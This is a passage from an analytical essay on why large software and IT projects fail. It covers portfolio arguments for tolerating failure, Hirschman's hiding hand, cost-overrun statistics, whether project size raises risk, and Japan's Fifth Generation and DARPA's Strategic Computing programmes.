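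The sceptics are right about the 1994 figures. The other surveys suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of projects are cancelled, and that many more miss a target but still produce something useful. These averages mostly describe ordinary projects, though, and are of little use for judging the most expensive ones.

### Why a sponsor might accept frequent failure

Counting every cancellation as a failure also hides some good decisions. When the Standish Group asked executives why projects were cancelled, 7.5 per cent of the answers were that the company no longer needed the system. Finishing those projects would have lowered the cancellation rate, but the companies would have spent more money on systems they didn't need.

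A software vendor's survey, described in the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand, also supports this view. Among teams that often reviewed their priorities, the project cancellation rate was 8 percentage points higher than among teams that rarely did, and reported returns were nearly 8 points higher. The result is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the vendor sells planning tools and the teams reported their own returns.

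The stronger argument for tolerating failure comes from investing. Suppose a company makes ten unrelated bets of $100 million each, about what Google Wave might have cost at most. Each has a one-in-ten chance of returning $2 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The ten bets cost $1 billion and return $2 billion on average, but the results vary a lot:

| Bets that succeed | Probability | Profit or loss |
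|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | $1 billion loss |
| One | 39% | $1 billion profit |
| Two | 19% | $3 billion profit |
| Three or more | 7% | At least $5 billion profit |

A company might fund ten projects of equal cost, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of returning 20 times its cost and otherwise returning nothing. On average, nine of the ten fail and the company still doubles its money, but a company that funded only projects likely to succeed would reject all ten. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With thirty such projects, the chance of losing everything falls to about 4 per cent.

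The company can do even better by stopping weak projects early. Suppose it spends $20 million on a trial of each idea before committing the other $80 million, and the trials expose two-thirds of the projects that would have failed without rejecting any good ones. On average, the trials would stop six projects and let four continue, cutting the total cost from $1 billion to $520 million with the same average return. This is the most favourable way to see Google's quick cancellation of Wave, especially since live editing survived in Google Docs.

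The argument that one success can make up for many failures applies only to projects that could return many times their cost. Even a payroll system that works perfectly does no more than pay people, so one success can't make up for nine broken systems like Phoenix.

A good portfolio is also hard to tell from a bad one by its results. These bets are profitable only if each has more than a one-in-twenty chance of success. If the true chance were one in fifty, all ten would fail 82 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the good portfolio. Ten failures therefore suggest a bad portfolio, but a manager can plausibly blame them on bad luck and ask for another billion.

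### Hirschman's hiding hand

The portfolio argument assumes that sponsors know roughly what the odds are. The economist Albert Hirschman thought it could be better if they didn't. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners expected to make pulp from nearby bamboo forests, but the bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened, as it does every few decades. The managers had to find bamboo elsewhere, and they began looking for other plants that could replace it. The mill ended up with more varied supplies than its planners had intended, though they might never have built it if they had known about the flowering.

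Hirschman thought people underestimate both how difficult a project will be and their own ability to solve problems, and that these two mistakes partly cancel out. People take on a challenge because it "looks easier and more manageable than it will turn out to be", as he wrote in a passage quoted by The American Conservative. By the time they discover how hard it is, they have gone too far to turn back and have to be inventive.

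Suppose a planner expects to spend £50 million on a project worth £60 million, and the true cost turns out to be £90 million:

| | Planner's forecast | If ingenuity rescues the project | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £50 million | £90 million | £90 million |
| Benefit | £60 million | £110 million | £50 million |
| Net result | £10 million gain | £20 million gain | £40 million loss |

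An accurate cost forecast would have stopped the project in both cases. Hirschman's argument works if the rescued projects gain more in total than the others lose.

Hirschman had studied only eleven development projects. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein presented Hirschman's idea sympathetically in his *Foreword to 2014 edition of Albert O. Hirschman, Development Projects Observed* (2014), but a year later he and Bent Flyvbjerg argued against it. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes an "evil twin" that hides disappointing benefits as well as high costs. It draws on a database of about 2,000 projects, mostly roads, railways, dams and other infrastructure. If Hirschman were right, benefits should usually have exceeded their forecasts by more than costs did, but this happened in only about a fifth of the projects. On average, costs were around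 40 per cent higher than forecast and benefits around 10 per cent lower, so a project had to promise about £1.55 of benefits for each pound of cost to break even.

A fifth would be enough if those projects had paid for the rest, as in the portfolio example, but the averages suggest that they didn't. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg (2016) concludes that ignorance is bad because it leads people to start projects they should not have started. He also accuses Hirschman of misrepresenting his own findings.

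The management scholar Lavagnon Ika replied in 2018 that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man version of Hirschman's argument. Comparing forecasts with results tends to miss benefits that nobody forecast or that took decades to appear, and these were much of what interested Hirschman. We can also learn little about software from the database, because a failed software product can leave behind code that other people reuse, whereas a half-built bridge is of little use. IBM's OS/360 may be a real case of the hiding hand, since it proved worth having despite its overrun.

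I don't think this makes the principle good advice. Even if some good projects began with a mistake, a sponsor can't tell in advance which mistakes will turn out well, and Hirschman's argument is very convenient for promoters who deliberately understate costs.

### When the portfolio argument fails

A portfolio protects its owner only if the bets can fail separately. Suppose all ten bets depend on people wearing headsets, which has an even chance of happening. If people do wear them, each bet has a one-in-five chance of success, and if they don't, every bet fails. Each bet still has a one-in-ten chance overall, and the average return is still $2 billion, but the chance of losing everything rises from 35 to 55 per cent. Making more bets of the same kind barely helps, because even thirty would all fail half the time.

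The arithmetic also assumes that a failed bet costs only $100 million. If each bet had a one-in-ten chance of costing an extra $1 billion, the average profit would disappear. A bet that went wrong in this way would cost 11 times what was planned, which is extreme, but West Sussex's new business software is expected to exceed that multiple. An investor can refuse to put more money into a start-up, but a council that has already switched off its old finance system has to keep paying until the new one works. A company can put itself in much the same position by staking its reputation on a project.

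Finally, the calculation leaves out harm to people who aren't investing. If each failure did $150 million of harm to other people, the nine expected failures would cost them $1.35 billion, more than the company's average profit of $1 billion, yet the company would still want to make the bets. Horizon's sub-postmasters had not agreed to the risk and had no share in any gains, so success in the Post Office's other projects would not make up for the harm to them.

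If failure is overcounted or worth its cost, expensive programmes to build autonomous systems should include many cancelled projects and a few successes whose returns exceed the losses on the rest. Sponsors should also be able to cancel unpromising projects early, and the losses should fall mainly on investors who chose to take the risk.

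## Does the risk grow with the size of the project?

If coordination gets harder as more people join a project, as Brooks thought, large projects should exceed their estimates by more than small ones do. To test this, researchers have collected records of thousands of ordinary projects and compared what each one cost with what its sponsor expected, because lists of famous failures aren't enough to settle the question. In the biggest collection, extreme overruns followed much the same pattern in large projects as in small ones. Other researchers have found that large projects do worse, and some of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure size.

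### What 4,677 projects cost

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, gathered records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. They got about half of the records from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies that agreed to share them. They could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of the projects.

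The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its sponsor expected. The mean was 1.8, because a few projects cost many times their estimates. The highest ratio was 280, from a tiny project to customise a workflow program that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

The paper also put 26.5 per cent of projects in the tail, meaning that they cost more than double their estimates, without making clear what this was a percentage of. *Author's clarification* (2023), a short note in the same journal, supplied the missing counts. The 26.5 per cent is a share of the projects that ran over budget, and the share of all projects is much smaller:

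| Actual cost | Projects | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the estimate | 2,807 | 60.0% |
| Up to double the estimate | 1,375 | 29.4% |
| More than double | 495 | 10.6% |

The 60 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a project can stay within budget by delivering less. The lowest ratio of actual to estimated cost in the data was 0.0014, and a project that costs 0.14 per cent of its estimate has almost certainly not delivered what its sponsor first wanted. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) reported in *Overspend?* that the typical public-sector project was also on budget, but that half of such projects had recently had their budgets cut, by an average of 75 per cent.

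### How rare the worst overruns are

In the 2022 data, about one in nine projects cost at least twice its estimate. Such overruns would almost never occur if they followed something like a bell curve, as many managers assume. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Double Whammy*, fitted such a curve to the middle of an earlier sample, where the ratio of actual to estimated cost averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If all projects followed that curve, fewer than one in ten billion would cost at least twice its estimate.

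Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the ratios above 2 have a *power-law tail*, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. (The "scaling laws" of AI research are also power laws, but they describe how a model's error falls as its developers use more computing power and data.) The density of projects at a ratio *x* is proportional to *x*^−2.3. Adding up the density over everything above *x* reduces the exponent by one, so the share of all projects that cost more than *x* times their estimates is

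*P*(ratio > *x*) = 0.106 × (*x*/2)^−1.3

For a ratio of 10, (10/2)^−1.3 is about 0.12, so about 12 per cent of the projects that more than double their estimates exceed them by a factor of more than ten. Those projects make up 1.3 per cent of all projects.

| Costs more than | Share of projects | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the estimate | 10.6% | 9 |
| 5 times | 3.2% | 31 |
| 10 times | 1.3% | 77 |
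| 20 times | 0.5% | 190 |
| 100 times | 0.07% | 1,500 |

Overruns become only about two and a half times rarer with each doubling of the ratio, however large the ratio already is. The formula seems to slightly underestimate the risk of very large overruns, because more projects in the study exceeded ten times their estimates than it predicts.

The tail also accounts for about half of the average ratio of cost to estimate. Under this formula, projects that cost more than twice their estimates cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. They are about a tenth of all projects, so they contribute roughly 0.9 to the overall mean of 1.8. A company that has finished twenty projects may well have had no disaster yet, in which case its own records will make the next project look safer than it is.

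Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that "the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist". They argue this because the most extreme part of the tail, taken alone, fits a power law with an exponent below 2, for which the theoretical mean is infinite. The actual mean must be finite, since no sponsor has infinite money, but the average in any sample depends heavily on whether it includes one or two catastrophes.

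The same lopsided pattern appears in data that Eveleens and Verhoef collected on 867 projects at one large company, which Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite in a 2013 paper. The median project came in 38 per cent under budget, but the average project cost nearly four times its estimate.

### The "one in six" figure

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), an earlier version of this research, examined 1,471 projects, whose costs exceeded their estimates by 27 per cent on average. It reported the better-known statistic that one in six was a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a rare and damaging event that people find easy to explain afterwards. The black swans cost three times their estimates on average and took almost 70 per cent longer than planned.

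According to the 2013 paper, black swans began at a cost ratio of only 1.48, and the worst of them pulled up the average, so the average doesn't mean that one project in six triples in cost. The public-sector study used an even lower threshold, 1.25, and 18 per cent of its 1,355 projects exceeded it. Both relied on US federal records, so their samples probably overlap a good deal, and the second figure doesn't independently confirm the first.

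The sample of 1,471 projects also has flaws that bias it in different directions. Most of the projects, 1,180, came from budget forms that US agencies file with the White House. The researchers treated these projects as finished once they had spent 90 per cent of their budgets, so some may have become more expensive later. Another 149 came from auditors' reports, which tend to concern projects already in trouble. The other 142 came from 20 of the roughly 200 private organisations the researchers approached.

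Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how Levi Strauss planned to spend less than $5 million on new business software and in 2008 took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. These figures don't show a 40-fold cost overrun, because the $5 million left out consultants' fees and the company had been unable to fill orders during the changeover, when it closed its three American distribution centres for a week. Still, the case shows that a project's budget can be a poor guide to the damage it can do, because a fairly cheap system may control everything a company ships.

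### A simulated project with 300 parts

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme overruns happen because the parts of a system depend on one another. They compare a project to a forest, where lightning burns only one clump of trees if the clumps stand apart but can burn a huge area if they touch.

To test the idea, they simulated a project with 300 components, each supposed to cost one unit. They gave 148 of the components no links to others and 150 of them between one and five links each. The last two were hubs, with links to 25 and 75 other components. In each run, the program picked one component at random and added between 0.1 and 280 units to its cost. It then added the same amount to the cost of every component that one linked to, directly or through others.

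The final cost depends mostly on where the problem starts. Suppose the problem adds 140 units, the average, to the cost of each component it affects. If it starts in a component with no links, the project costs 440 units instead of 300, about 1.5 times its estimate. If it starts in the larger hub, at least 76 components each cost 140 units more, and the project costs more than 36 times its estimate. Over 5,000 runs, the ratios of final to estimated cost had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

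The simulation shows that links between components are enough to turn one fault into an extreme overrun, but real overruns may happen differently, because other processes also produce power laws. In 2013 Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggested that escalation of commitment is one such process, since projects that have already used a lot of money tend to be given more.

The simulation also matches real projects less closely than the two exponents suggest. The simulated tail begins at a ratio of about 29, while the real one begins at 2, and a statistical test came fairly close to rejecting the power law for the simulated data (*p* = 0.07). The researchers took the upper limit of 280 units from the worst project in their own data, so no simulated project can cost more than 281 times its estimate. The simulation leaves out engineers, who often notice a fault and contain it. The researchers suggest that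 intervention may not make much difference, because the simulation resembles reality without it. But they chose the model's settings themselves, so the resemblance is weak support for that conclusion.

Every simulated project had the same 300 components, so the simulation can't show whether larger systems do worse. Its results are consistent with size making no difference. In a system of 3,000 components with a hub linked to 750 of them, trouble in the hub would still multiply the cost by about 36. That multiple would rise with size only if a fault in a larger system tended to reach a larger *share* of the components.

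### No visible effect of size

Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided their projects into three equal groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the groups' tails (*p* = 0.863). If size made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one they saw about 86 per cent of the time. Short, medium and long projects didn't differ significantly either.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that size makes projects fail, and it comes from researchers who have spent years warning about large ones. However, the "large" projects were not very large. The average estimate across the whole sample was $6.6 million, so the average for the top third could have been at most about $20 million, even if those projects had accounted for all the money. The FAA expected its Advanced Automation System to cost $4.8 billion, about eight times the largest estimate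 in the sample. The result therefore suggests that a $20 million project is no more prone to extreme overruns than a $200,000 one, but it is much weaker evidence about projects that cost billions.

The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations seldom keep final figures for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that including them would make the results look worse. Leaving them out could also hide an effect of size. Suppose 20 in every 100 large projects are on course to more than double in cost, and their sponsors cancel half of those because finishing them would be so expensive. Ten of the remaining 90, or 11 per cent, will more than double in cost. That is almost exactly the rate in the whole sample, even though the true risk was nearly twice as high. Confirm, the travel reservation system, would have been missing from the data because it was abandoned.

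The researchers approached 367 firms, but only 29 took part. Some of the 29 were consultancies that supplied records from many clients, so the data cover 872 firms. Firms that keep careful records and are willing to share them are probably better than average at running projects.

The public-sector study found that one kind of size, a project's duration, does matter. Each additional year raised the average overrun by 4.2 percentage points. If that is right, a five-year project would overrun by about 17 points more than a one-year project, which is noticeable but small compared with the most extreme overruns. The later study compared only those extreme overruns, so both results could be correct.

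### The same ratio can mean a much larger loss

Even if a project's size has no effect on the ratio of its final cost to its estimate, a larger project can overrun by far more money. Suppose a $1 million project and a $1 billion project both have a 1.3 per cent chance of costing more than ten times their estimates. If that happens, the sponsor of the smaller project has to find more than $9 million extra, which a government department or a big company can usually manage, while the sponsor of the larger one has to find more than $9 billion.

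A sponsor could instead spend the $1 billion on a thousand unrelated projects of $1 million each. About 13 of them would be on course to cost more than ten times their estimates, but the sponsor could cancel each one as the trouble emerged and lose little. With a single $1 billion project, the sponsor has a 60 per cent chance of staying within budget and about a one in 77 chance of a bill above $10 billion.

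Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise companies to break big projects into smaller ones. They also suggest a stress test, in which a company asks whether it could survive its largest technology project going 400 per cent over budget and delivering only a quarter to a half of the expected benefits. But breaking up a project helps less if the pieces have to work together, because the sponsor can't simply cancel an essential piece that fails and keep the rest.

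### Studies in which large projects do worse

A British survey by Chris Sauer, Andrew Gemino and Blaize Horner Reich found a strong effect of size. Gemino, Reich and Sauer (2007), in *Beyond Chaos*, explain that they recruited project managers through the trade newspaper *Computer Weekly* and asked each about the last project they had completed or abandoned. They analysed 412 projects. Holgeid and Thompson (2013), in *A Reflection on Why Large Public Projects Fail*, report how the risk of underperforming rose with the amount of work:

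| Effort, person-months | Risk of underperforming |
|---|---|
| Less than 24 | 25% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 to 2,400 | 75% |
| More than 2,400 | No successes |

The upper limit of 2,400 person-months is 200 person-years, and OS/360 took about 25 times as much work. Unlike Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, the British researchers included abandoned projects, and they counted missed deadlines and missing features as well as cost. But the average project in their survey took about 200 person-months, so there were probably few in the bottom rows. They also excluded six projects that had extremely large budgets, ran for more than five years or had inconsistent figures.

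Accounts of the survey disagree about whether budget mattered too. Holgeid and Thompson say the risk rose with budget as well as effort, while the consultant Jack Vinson, in his summary *How many of your IT projects fail?* (2007), says budget made no difference. The disagreement matters because a budget is set before the work starts, whereas effort may reflect what happened after it started.

Others have claimed an even stronger effect. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, both the CHAOS reports and the software metrics researcher Capers Jones found almost no success among projects above $6 million. Many academics distrust both sets of figures.

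### How the measure of size affects the answer

*How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) reports that overruns grew with project size in studies that measured size by actual cost, but stayed the same or shrank in studies that used estimated cost.

They argue that some of this is a statistical illusion. As an invented example, take six projects, three with an estimate of £10 million and three with an estimate of £20 million. Size has no effect on their overruns:

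| Project | Estimate, £ million | Actual cost, £ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| F | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

When the projects are grouped by estimate, the average ratio is 1.17 in both groups. When they are grouped by actual cost, the average is 0.67 for the three cheapest (A, B and D) and 1.67 for the three most expensive (C, E and F). The expensive projects seem much riskier in the second grouping only because some of them became expensive by overrunning.

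Grouping projects by estimated size can mislead in the opposite direction, by making small projects look worse than they are. A large project that was badly underestimated is counted as a small one with a huge overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues grouped their projects by estimate, which could have hidden a real tendency for large projects to do worse. The British table would instead make large projects look worse than they are if the managers reported the effort they had actually spent.

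Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that none of these observational studies is reliable evidence that size affects the accuracy of estimates. They have more confidence in controlled experiments, in which people underestimated larger tasks by more than smaller ones. But those tasks were all small, so the finding may not apply to something as large as a national health records system.

Many researchers report that larger projects produce more per hour of work, although a number of practitioners believe the reverse. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham warn that the usual statistical methods can give misleading answers about productivity too.

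*What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2013) found that percentage overruns did not depend on size for roads or railways. Larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns, but the result was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded projects that had taken 13 years or more to build.

### Whether the method matters more than the size

Size may be harmful mainly when a large project is badly managed. Teams that use agile methods deliver software in small steps and expect the requirements to change. Some engineers think these methods suit only small projects, because large ones need more planning up front.

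The Norwegian researcher Magne Jørgensen tested this by asking participants at a seminar in Oslo in March 2015 about their most recent project. His paper *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?* analyses 101 of these projects. It counts a project as acceptable if the respondent rated its client benefits, cost control and time control as at least acceptable.

| Budget | Projects | Agile | Partly agile | Not agile |
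|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 48 | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| €1 million to €10 million | 26 | 46% | 40% | 0% |
| Over €10 million | 27 | 67% | 60% | 0% |

The method made little difference among small projects, but none of the larger projects that didn't use agile methods was acceptable. Across all three methods, about 65 per cent of small-budget projects were acceptable, compared with 35 per cent of medium-budget ones and 56 per cent of large-budget ones, so outcomes didn't get steadily worse with size.

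The zeros come from only nine projects. If each had the same chance of success as the agile and partly agile projects of similar size, about 55 per cent, the chance that none would succeed would be less than one in a thousand. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others. Respondents judged how agile their own projects had been, and Jørgensen warns that believers in a method may say a failed project wasn't using it properly. More capable organisations may also have been quicker to adopt agile methods. The launch of HealthCare.gov failed even though its main contractor worked in short sprints.

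### What data would settle the question

A convincing study would have to record every project when its sponsor approves it, and keep following it even if the sponsor cancels it. It would need a measure of size that doesn't depend on cost, such as the number of users or the number of other systems the software must exchange data with. It would also have to record what each project delivered, so that a project that stayed within budget by dropping half its features wouldn't count as a success.

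Above all, a study that could answer this question would need many more large projects. Suppose 10.6 per cent of small projects more than double in cost, and 20 per cent of large ones do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 230 projects of each kind. If they were instead comparing the shares that exceed ten times their estimated cost, and these were 1.3 per cent of small projects and 2.6 per cent of large ones, they would need nearly 1,800 of each for the same chance of detection. If "large" means a billion dollars or more, there may not be that many software projects.

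Most existing collections are far smaller. Shape of Code's *Repo of software estimation datasets* (2025), a blog post announcing a public archive of such data, complains that most of the datasets researchers use are minuscule. The US government is probably best placed to build a better collection, because its agencies already have to report the estimated and actual costs of their IT projects every year. It would mainly have to add an independent measure of project size and keep the records of abandoned projects.

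## State-funded machine intelligence programmes of the 1980s

Databases of IT projects are a poor guide to attempts to build intelligent machines, because most ordinary projects used methods already known to work. The closest early precedents are two government programmes, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative. Each spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, and neither produced the thinking machines the public had been led to expect. People involved in both wrote unusually frank accounts of what went wrong, though two cases can't show how often such programmes fail.

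### Japan's bet on logic

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with their foreign rivals, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to show that they could invent as well as copy. Its planning committees held more than a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. They proposed a "fifth generation" of computers, to follow those built from valves, transistors and two kinds of integrated circuit. The work began in April 1982 at a new Tokyo institute called ICOT, staffed mostly by engineers on loan from Japanese companies, and ended in March 1993, a year later than planned. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, gives the budget for each stage:

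| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget, ¥ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 |
| Final | 1989–92 | A complete prototype | 24.6 |

The Fifth Generation Computer Project spent ¥54.15 billion ($416.5 million) over eleven years, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. This was a lot for a single research institute but not for the computer industry. IBM alone spent about ¥370 billion on research and development in 1982, nearly seven times the project's total.

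The formal target was a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. The public expected more, partly because the first announcement described machines that would understand language and reason like experts.

MITI's planners bet on *logic programming*, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. Most programming languages instead require the programmer to list the steps the computer should take. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cara's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out who Cara's grandparent is, or whose grandparent Ann is, without separate instructions for each question. The best-known such language was Prolog, which European researchers had developed in the 1970s.

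Logic programming also seemed ideal for computers with many processors. If a rule has two conditions, two processors can check them at the same time, and if five rules might lead to an answer, five processors can try one each. The planners hoped to use one language both to express knowledge and to divide the work among the processors.

This was harder than it looked, because processors working together have to wait for one another and exchange messages, and Prolog had no good way to express that. ICOT therefore switched to a new language, KL1, based on work by its researcher Kazunori Ueda. Each rule in KL1 begins with a test called a *guard*. The computer commits to the first rule whose guard succeeds and discards the others, which makes the processors much easier to coordinate. But it can't go back and try the alternatives. A Prolog program can find all of Cara's grandparents by trying every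 rule and fact in turn, whereas a KL1 programmer has to write that search by hand.

David Warren, who had written an influential Prolog compiler, thought ICOT had given up too much. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he said KL1 was too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the machine's basic language. Warren was not neutral, since his own group was developing a rival that kept Prolog's search, but KL1 had indeed lost automatic search.

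### A target met and a product nobody bought

ICOT met its main target. Its final machines, the largest with 512 processors, exceeded 100 million inferences a second. Prolog had reached at most 40,000 a second when MITI announced the project, so the speed rose at least 2,500-fold. ICOT also wrote an operating system entirely in its own language. Its theorem prover ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and later solved some open problems in algebra.

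Hardly anyone outside the project could use this software because it ran only on ICOT's machines. According to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, a committee that MITI set up to assess the results rated them highly as research but thought they were too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

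Foreign researchers who came to Tokyo that month to evaluate the project had similar doubts about its applications. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found the applications well made but thought similar programs already existed on ordinary computers. Ehud Shapiro, whose own language had inspired KL1, agreed that they showed the approach was practical but did not show it was better. Shapiro (1992) blamed this partly on the short time left for applications, but mainly on having ICOT's staff write them instead of people who needed them. Google Wave's engineers came to a similar conclusion about talking to users.

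### Why ordinary processors caught up

ICOT designed special hardware to run logic programs quickly. The makers of ordinary processors were selling them in huge numbers, so they could afford to keep redesigning them. Suppose a specialised machine is ten times as fast as anything on sale when its design begins, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months. If the machine takes three years to build, it will be only 2.5 times as fast as ordinary processors when it is first switched on, and two years later it will be no faster.

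By 1992, Warren reported, advanced commercial processors matched ICOT's earlier workstations at running logic programs. ICOT then spent two more years and ¥2.6 billion making its software work on ordinary computers. By late 1993 one DEC workstation could make 3.7 million inferences a second in KL1. Kahaner's summary implies about 200,000 for each processor in ICOT's final machines, so the workstation was roughly eighteen times as fast as one of them. If we ignore the time processors spend communicating, 27 such workstations would have matched the project's target.

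ICOT had software problems as well as hardware ones. Carl Hewitt, a long-standing critic of logic programming, argues in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that ICOT's compilers were far slower than those descended from Simula, an older and more conventional language.

The German logician Wolfgang Bibel thought specialised machines would eventually outperform general-purpose ones, though he conceded in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that general-purpose machines were still improving fast enough to cancel out the advantage. In a sense, his prediction came true, since AI developers now depend on specialised parallel chips. But those chips are designed for neural network arithmetic instead of logic, and they grew out of graphics chips that people had bought to play video games.

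### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's announcement alarmed other governments. Britain started the Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA asked for about $600 million for the first five years and had spent roughly $1 billion by 1993. The main history of the initiative is *Strategic Computing* (2002), by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

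DARPA's plan resembled a pyramid. Shared facilities, such as a service for making experimental chips, formed the base. The next layers were new chips and parallel computers, then research on vision, speech, language and *expert systems*, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The top layer consisted of three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" to advise Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

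DARPA's leaders disagreed about what the applications were for. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, mainly wanted to advance the technology. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture, and wanted demonstrations that would force researchers to produce something useful. The published plan combined both ideas. Each application depended on underlying research, and the plan's charts showed when the necessary breakthroughs were due.

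### A vehicle that could follow one road

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was the most ambitious of the three. DARPA ultimately wanted a scout that could plan its own route and cover about 50 km of roads and open country at up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need between 10 and 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what conventional computers could then manage. In 1984 Martin Marietta, a defence company, won a contract initially worth about $10.6 million to build the vehicle and combine other people's research in it. The company built an eight-wheeled box about the size of a delivery van and tested it near Denver.

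The ALV followed roads mainly by colour. Its computer subtracted the amount of blue from the amount of red at every point in each video camera image. Asphalt is slightly bluish, and the dirt beside it was reddish, so a low result usually meant road. The computer traced the edges of the low-value region, worked out where they lay on the ground ahead, and steered between them. A laser scanner measured distances to obstacles.

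These invented brightness figures show how the method works and how it can fail. Suppose the computer treats anything below 20 as road:

| Surface | Red | Blue | Red minus blue | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt in sunlight | 100 | 110 | −10 | Road |
| Dirt in sunlight | 150 | 90 | 60 | Not road |
| Dirt in shadow | 50 | 45 | 5 | Road |

Shadows, mud on the asphalt and a change in the angle of the sun could confuse the ALV. Engineers could adjust the settings for a particular day's conditions, but this did little to prepare the vehicle for an unfamiliar road.

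Driving faster was harder because the vehicle travelled further while the computer interpreted each picture. If that took two seconds, the vehicle would cover less than 2 m at 3 km/h, but 33 m at 60 km/h. In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, the ALV drove about 1 km along a road at around 3 km/h. Later demonstrations covered up to 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, and accounts of its eventual top speed on a road range from 20 to 31 km/h. In 1987 researchers from Hughes, another defence company, got it to cross about 600 m of rough ground at about 3 km/h while avoiding rocks and gullies.

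DARPA wound down the ALV in 1988. Roland and Shiman describe how preparing for demonstrations took up much of the effort, leaving less for adopting better methods from the universities. The vehicle was still far from its planned speed, and the Army had little use for a large, slow scout that could lose its way because of a shadow.

A shortage of computing power can't fully explain the ALV's slowness. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove a van at up to 96 km/h on an empty motorway with modest computers. The computers tracked only a few small patches of the picture and used the van's motion to predict where the road's edges would appear next. Motorways are much easier to drive on than open country, but the comparison suggests that DARPA could have got more from the computers it had.

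### Four explanations for two disappointments

Weak demand explains much of what happened to the Fifth Generation. ICOT built machines that worked, but few people wanted them. Earlier trials with outside users would probably have revealed the problem. The ALV is a less clear case, because the Army might well have wanted a vehicle that met the original specification.

Coordination was more important in the American programme. Roland and Shiman mainly criticise DARPA for never making the connections its plan depended on. Researchers produced new parallel computers and better vision programs, but these often came too late for the applications or did not fit them. Martin Marietta had to get its vehicle moving by a fixed date, so it relied heavily on equipment it could already buy. The worst trouble came in combining separately built parts, as one would expect on the coordination view.

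Size alone was probably not the cause. In fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and about 500 people at other companies worked for it under contract. Together they were fewer than the people who worked on OS/360 at its peak. The parts they built fitted together fairly well because nearly all of them used KL1, but this also meant that nearly everything would suffer if KL1 was the wrong choice. In terms of the portfolio argument, Japan had made many bets that could all fail for the same reason.

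MITI and DARPA were both optimistic, setting dates for results that nobody knew how to achieve. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, thought people were confused about whether Japan was doing basic research or advanced development. Warren thought the project's fixed phases and hardware deliverables were more suitable for an industrial project and had prevented changes of direction. Most of ICOT's staff went back to their companies after about three years, which made long-term research harder.

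Bibel thought it was a virtue to keep the same goals for ten years, which can be right when a method needs time to mature. But by the middle of the project, ICOT knew that Prolog did not suit parallel machines and that commercial processors were improving quickly. It changed the language but kept building special hardware, and continuing with the hardware looks like a mistake even without much hindsight.

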